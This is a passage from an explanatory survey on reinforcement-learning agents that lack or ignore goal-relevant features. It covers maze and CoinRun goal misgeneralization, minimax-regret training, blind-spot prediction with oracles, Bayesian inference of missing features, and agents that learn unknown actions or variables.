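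The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. To test whether the policy used these 11 channels, the researchers overwrote them with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

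The maze result shows that we can't conclude an agent lacks a representation of its goal just because it goes to the wrong place. It also suggests looking at earlier layers, since information in the middle of a network may be gone by the penultimate layer. But it doesn't show that the CoinRun agent represents the coin. The cheese moved around within the corner, so the maze agent had more reason to track its goal than the CoinRun agent did.

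The CoinRun evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the weak agent's final features contain little information about the coin that a help-seeking rule could easily use. Using the raw image doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because a coin takes up few pixels and nothing in Deep SVDD's training indicates that it matters more than the background. The image-based reference policy learned the coin's importance from rewards in the test levels.

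### Keeping a feature during training

Designers who expect the coin's position to change after training can vary it during training. If they don't know which variations matter, they can have an adversary search for them, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best achievable return there minus the policy's expected return. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those.

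For example, suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes and reaching it earns 1 point. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.999. If ordinary training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may settle on this policy. But the policy has a regret of 1 in the remaining maze, so the adversary would keep choosing such mazes until the agent learned to go to the cheese.

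Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. This bound applies when the policy observes the whole level, and they prove a slightly weaker one for partial observation. In their grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than training on a fixed random mixture, but some agents still learned the wrong goal.

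The method requires a simulator that can produce levels with the cheese elsewhere and reward the agent correctly in them. If no level available before deployment separates the two goals, the adversary has no useful level to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to help-seeking as an alternative for such cases.

Another approach is to make the network represent more of the scene than the reward requires. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024), a world model with an adaptive representation reconstructed new enemies in harder CoinRun levels. The other methods' reconstructions left these enemies out, so training a network to reproduce images doesn't guarantee it will represent every new object. Training on inverse dynamics would do even less to make the network represent the coin, as with the traffic light.

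Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claim in *CoinRun* that an agent from their company, Aligned AI, solves the CoinRun problem by extending an underdefined goal to new situations. They describe the problem as a simplified example of goal misgeneralization.

### True states that look alike

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents whose inputs lack the relevant feature, whereas the coin was visible in the image. Its example is a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over, and more training in that simulator wouldn't help.

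They define a *blind spot* as a state, as the agent sees it, that corresponds to at least one true state in which the agent's action is unacceptable. They train a separate model to predict blind spots, so that the agent can ask for help there. Retraining the policy wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent should sometimes stop and sometimes drive on when it receives the same input.

The predictor learns from an *oracle*, a person or program that sees the true state and knows which actions are acceptable. An "acceptable" label can mislead because it applies only to the true state that the oracle saw. If an ambulance is present in 5% of the situations that look alike to the car, there is a 36% chance that 20 labels in a row will all be "acceptable", even though the state is a blind spot. Demonstrations can also mislead, because when the oracle brakes where the agent would steer, the agent's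 choice may be wrong or both actions may be fine.

The method therefore estimates how often the labels are wrong and combines all the labels for each state into one label with a confidence level. It then trains a random forest, which is a set of decision trees, to predict blind spots in states the oracle hasn't labeled. Because blind spots are rare, it repeats the known ones during training so that the forest doesn't learn to classify every state as safe.

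One test used the game FlappyBird, in which the agent steers a bird between pipes. The agent had learned to fly high when approaching pipes. In the altered game, flying high near copper pipes lost the agent 100 points, while steel pipes were as safe as before. The agent couldn't observe what the pipes were made of. The table shows the average reward and the share of steps in which the agent asked the oracle for an action. A strict oracle accepts only the best action, while a lenient one rejects only the more serious mistakes.

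| Training feedback | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| None (never asks) | −319, 0% | −316, 0% |
| Demonstrations | −198, 20% | −186, 23% |
| Demonstrations, then checks on differing actions | −151, 25% | −373, 5% |
| Corrections while the agent acts | −147, 21% | −125, 14% |
| None (always asks) | 13, 100% | 13, 100% |

With corrections from the lenient oracle, the agent avoided 58% of the loss by asking in 14% of steps. Corrections work well because they show the oracle the situations that the agent's own policy leads to, much as in DAgger. By contrast, a demonstrator who flies low near copper pipes never shows what happens to a bird that flies high. In one case, this left the agent worse off than if it had never asked. The lenient oracle had approved the agent's actions at the start of the approach, so the agent didn't ask there and then flew high into danger.

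Ramakrishnan and colleagues didn't compare their predictor with asking at random, so we don't know how much the agent gains from knowing *where* to ask.

The method also assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe. In the second game, the agent catches falling fruit but can't tell good fruit from bad. Bad fruit falls only in the right half of the screen, and the agent observes the fruit's position, so it can learn that fruit on the right is risky. If 20% of the fruit there were bad, an agent with a perfect predictor would ask about all of it, and 80% of its questions would be about good fruit. If bad fruit fell evenly across the whole screen, the agent could only ask about all fruit or accept the risk.

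### Inferring which feature an actor lacks

A predictor of blind spots doesn't identify what is missing. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, address that problem from the position of an observer who watches an actor make mistakes. The actor can be an RL agent, a robot or a person. Their *Generative Error Model* (GEM) assumes that the actor behaves as follows:

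1. It can't observe certain features of the true state. A vector b records which ones, with a 1 for each missing feature.
2. It acts as if each missing feature had some particular value.
3. It takes the best action for this assumed state, except that with probability η it acts at random.

The observer uses the recorded states, actions and errors D to calculate P(b, η | D), the probability of each combination of missing features and noise level.

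For example, suppose a robot should collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it approaches all five red objects it meets. Assume that it does the opposite of what it intends 10% of the time. If it can't see color and treats everything as green, the probability of this behavior is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If it can see color, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Color blindness is therefore a far better explanation. If the robot had also avoided many green objects, a higher error rate would have become more plausible.

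After 100 observations in a similar task on a 10 by 10 grid, GEM assigned a probability of 70% to the correct answer, that only color was missing. It overestimated the noise, with 40% as the most likely value when the true value was 10%. Modeling noise was still useful. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version that assumed almost no noise attributed many of the random actions to additional missing features.

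Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested GEM on people. The participants memorized three recipes and prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 7% of their actions were errors involving salt or sugar, and about 17% were other errors. The observer had to work out which of 14 ingredient locations a participant couldn't identify, given that there were at most three. There are 470 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. GEM found exactly the right pair, salt and sugar, in about 30% of cases.

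This information can guide the choice of remedy. If an agent can't see a feature, more practice won't help, but a sensor or warning light might. If it sees everything and still errs, training or reminders are more suitable. But GEM chooses from a list of features that the observer already has, so it can detect that an agent is color-blind only if the list includes color. The observer must also know the best policy.

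### Learning that an option or a variable exists

An agent may not know what it is missing. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies this problem for actions. A humanoid robot with more than 20 joints, for example, has far more possible movements than its designers could list. The paper's agent knows that there may be useful actions it hasn't discovered, and it has an *explore* action that sometimes reveals one.

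The paper shows that whether the agent can learn to act almost optimally depends on how quickly its chance of discovering a new action falls as its attempts fail. Let D(t) be the probability that attempt t succeeds when one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. If D(t) is always below 1 and the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is finite, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behavior. If the sum is infinite, the paper's algorithm eventually achieves it. The table shows the probability that the action is still undiscovered after a given number of attempts.

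| D(t) | Sum | After 10 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | Infinite | 90% | 0.004% |
| 1/(t + 1) | Infinite | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | Finite | 55% | 50% |

In the last row, the agent has a 50% chance of never finding the action, however long it tries. This remains true even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward that action earns.

Halpern and colleagues consider unknown *states* less of a problem, because an agent can recognize a new state when it reaches one. But an agent that lacks a feature may not recognize a new state, because it may look like an old one.

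In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), an expert can reveal missing variables as well as actions. The expert occasionally points out that a different action would have been better, and the agent may not have known about that action. The agent can discover a missing variable in two ways.

One way an agent can discover that its features omit something is through conflicting advice. Suppose a person tells our robot on Monday that it should have walked around the pond instead of across the ice, and on Thursday that it should have walked across. If every variable the robot knows had the same value on both days, the advice seems contradictory. The robot then asks what was different, and the person answers "the thickness of the ice".

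The other way the agent can discover an unknown variable is through a reward it can't explain. If the same known state earns 10 points on one visit and 0 on another, the reward must depend on a variable the agent doesn't know, and the agent asks for its name. This inference is valid because Innes and Lascarides assume that rewards are deterministic.

When the agent learns of a new variable, it discards its old counts of transitions, because they don't include that variable, but uses the conclusions it drew from them as a starting point. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average shortfall eventually drops below the level that the expert tolerates, provided every variable affects the best action in some state.

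The experiments used a small task in which a robot fetches coffee, and a factory task with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The factory agent knew only one variable and four actions at first. In both tasks, the agent learned to act almost optimally, and it learned faster than a version that started over after each discovery. A more tolerant expert never told the coffee robot that it could take an umbrella, but the umbrella would have increased the robot's reward only slightly.

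The expert in these experiments knows everything and never makes mistakes. A real person might give contradictory advice by accident, and the agent would then ask for a variable that doesn't exist. A noise term like the one in GEM could help, but Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

Their agent can also observe a variable as soon as it learns that the variable exists. In practice, telling the robot that the thickness of the ice matters doesn't enable it to measure the thickness, so it would still have to ask somebody before each crossing.

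### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on where the information is lost. If the designers suspect that a particular fact matters, they can test where it is lost by training separate classifiers to predict it from the agent's features, its raw inputs and its recent history.

| What the designers find | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The fact is in the features, but the policy doesn't act on it | Retrain the policy with cases where the fact matters, or edit its activations |
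| The fact is in the raw inputs or history, but not in the features | A richer representation, more varied training or a longer memory |
| The fact is in none of these, but a device could measure it | A new sensor |
| No practical device could measure it, but a person knows it | A question to that person whenever the answer would change the action |

The maze agent seems to belong in the first row and the CoinRun agent probably in the second. The information may be present even if a classifier fails to find it, since a more flexible classifier might succeed. Each test also needs labeled examples, such as images with and without a coin, so it can't uncover a fact nobody has thought of. Designers can look for such facts by collecting cases where an expert recommends different actions in situations that look the same to the agent.

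If each question to a person costs $10 and a sensor costs $2,000, the sensor pays for itself once it has replaced 200 questions. But a robot with new friction sensors also has to train on slippery ground, or its network may learn to ignore the readings.
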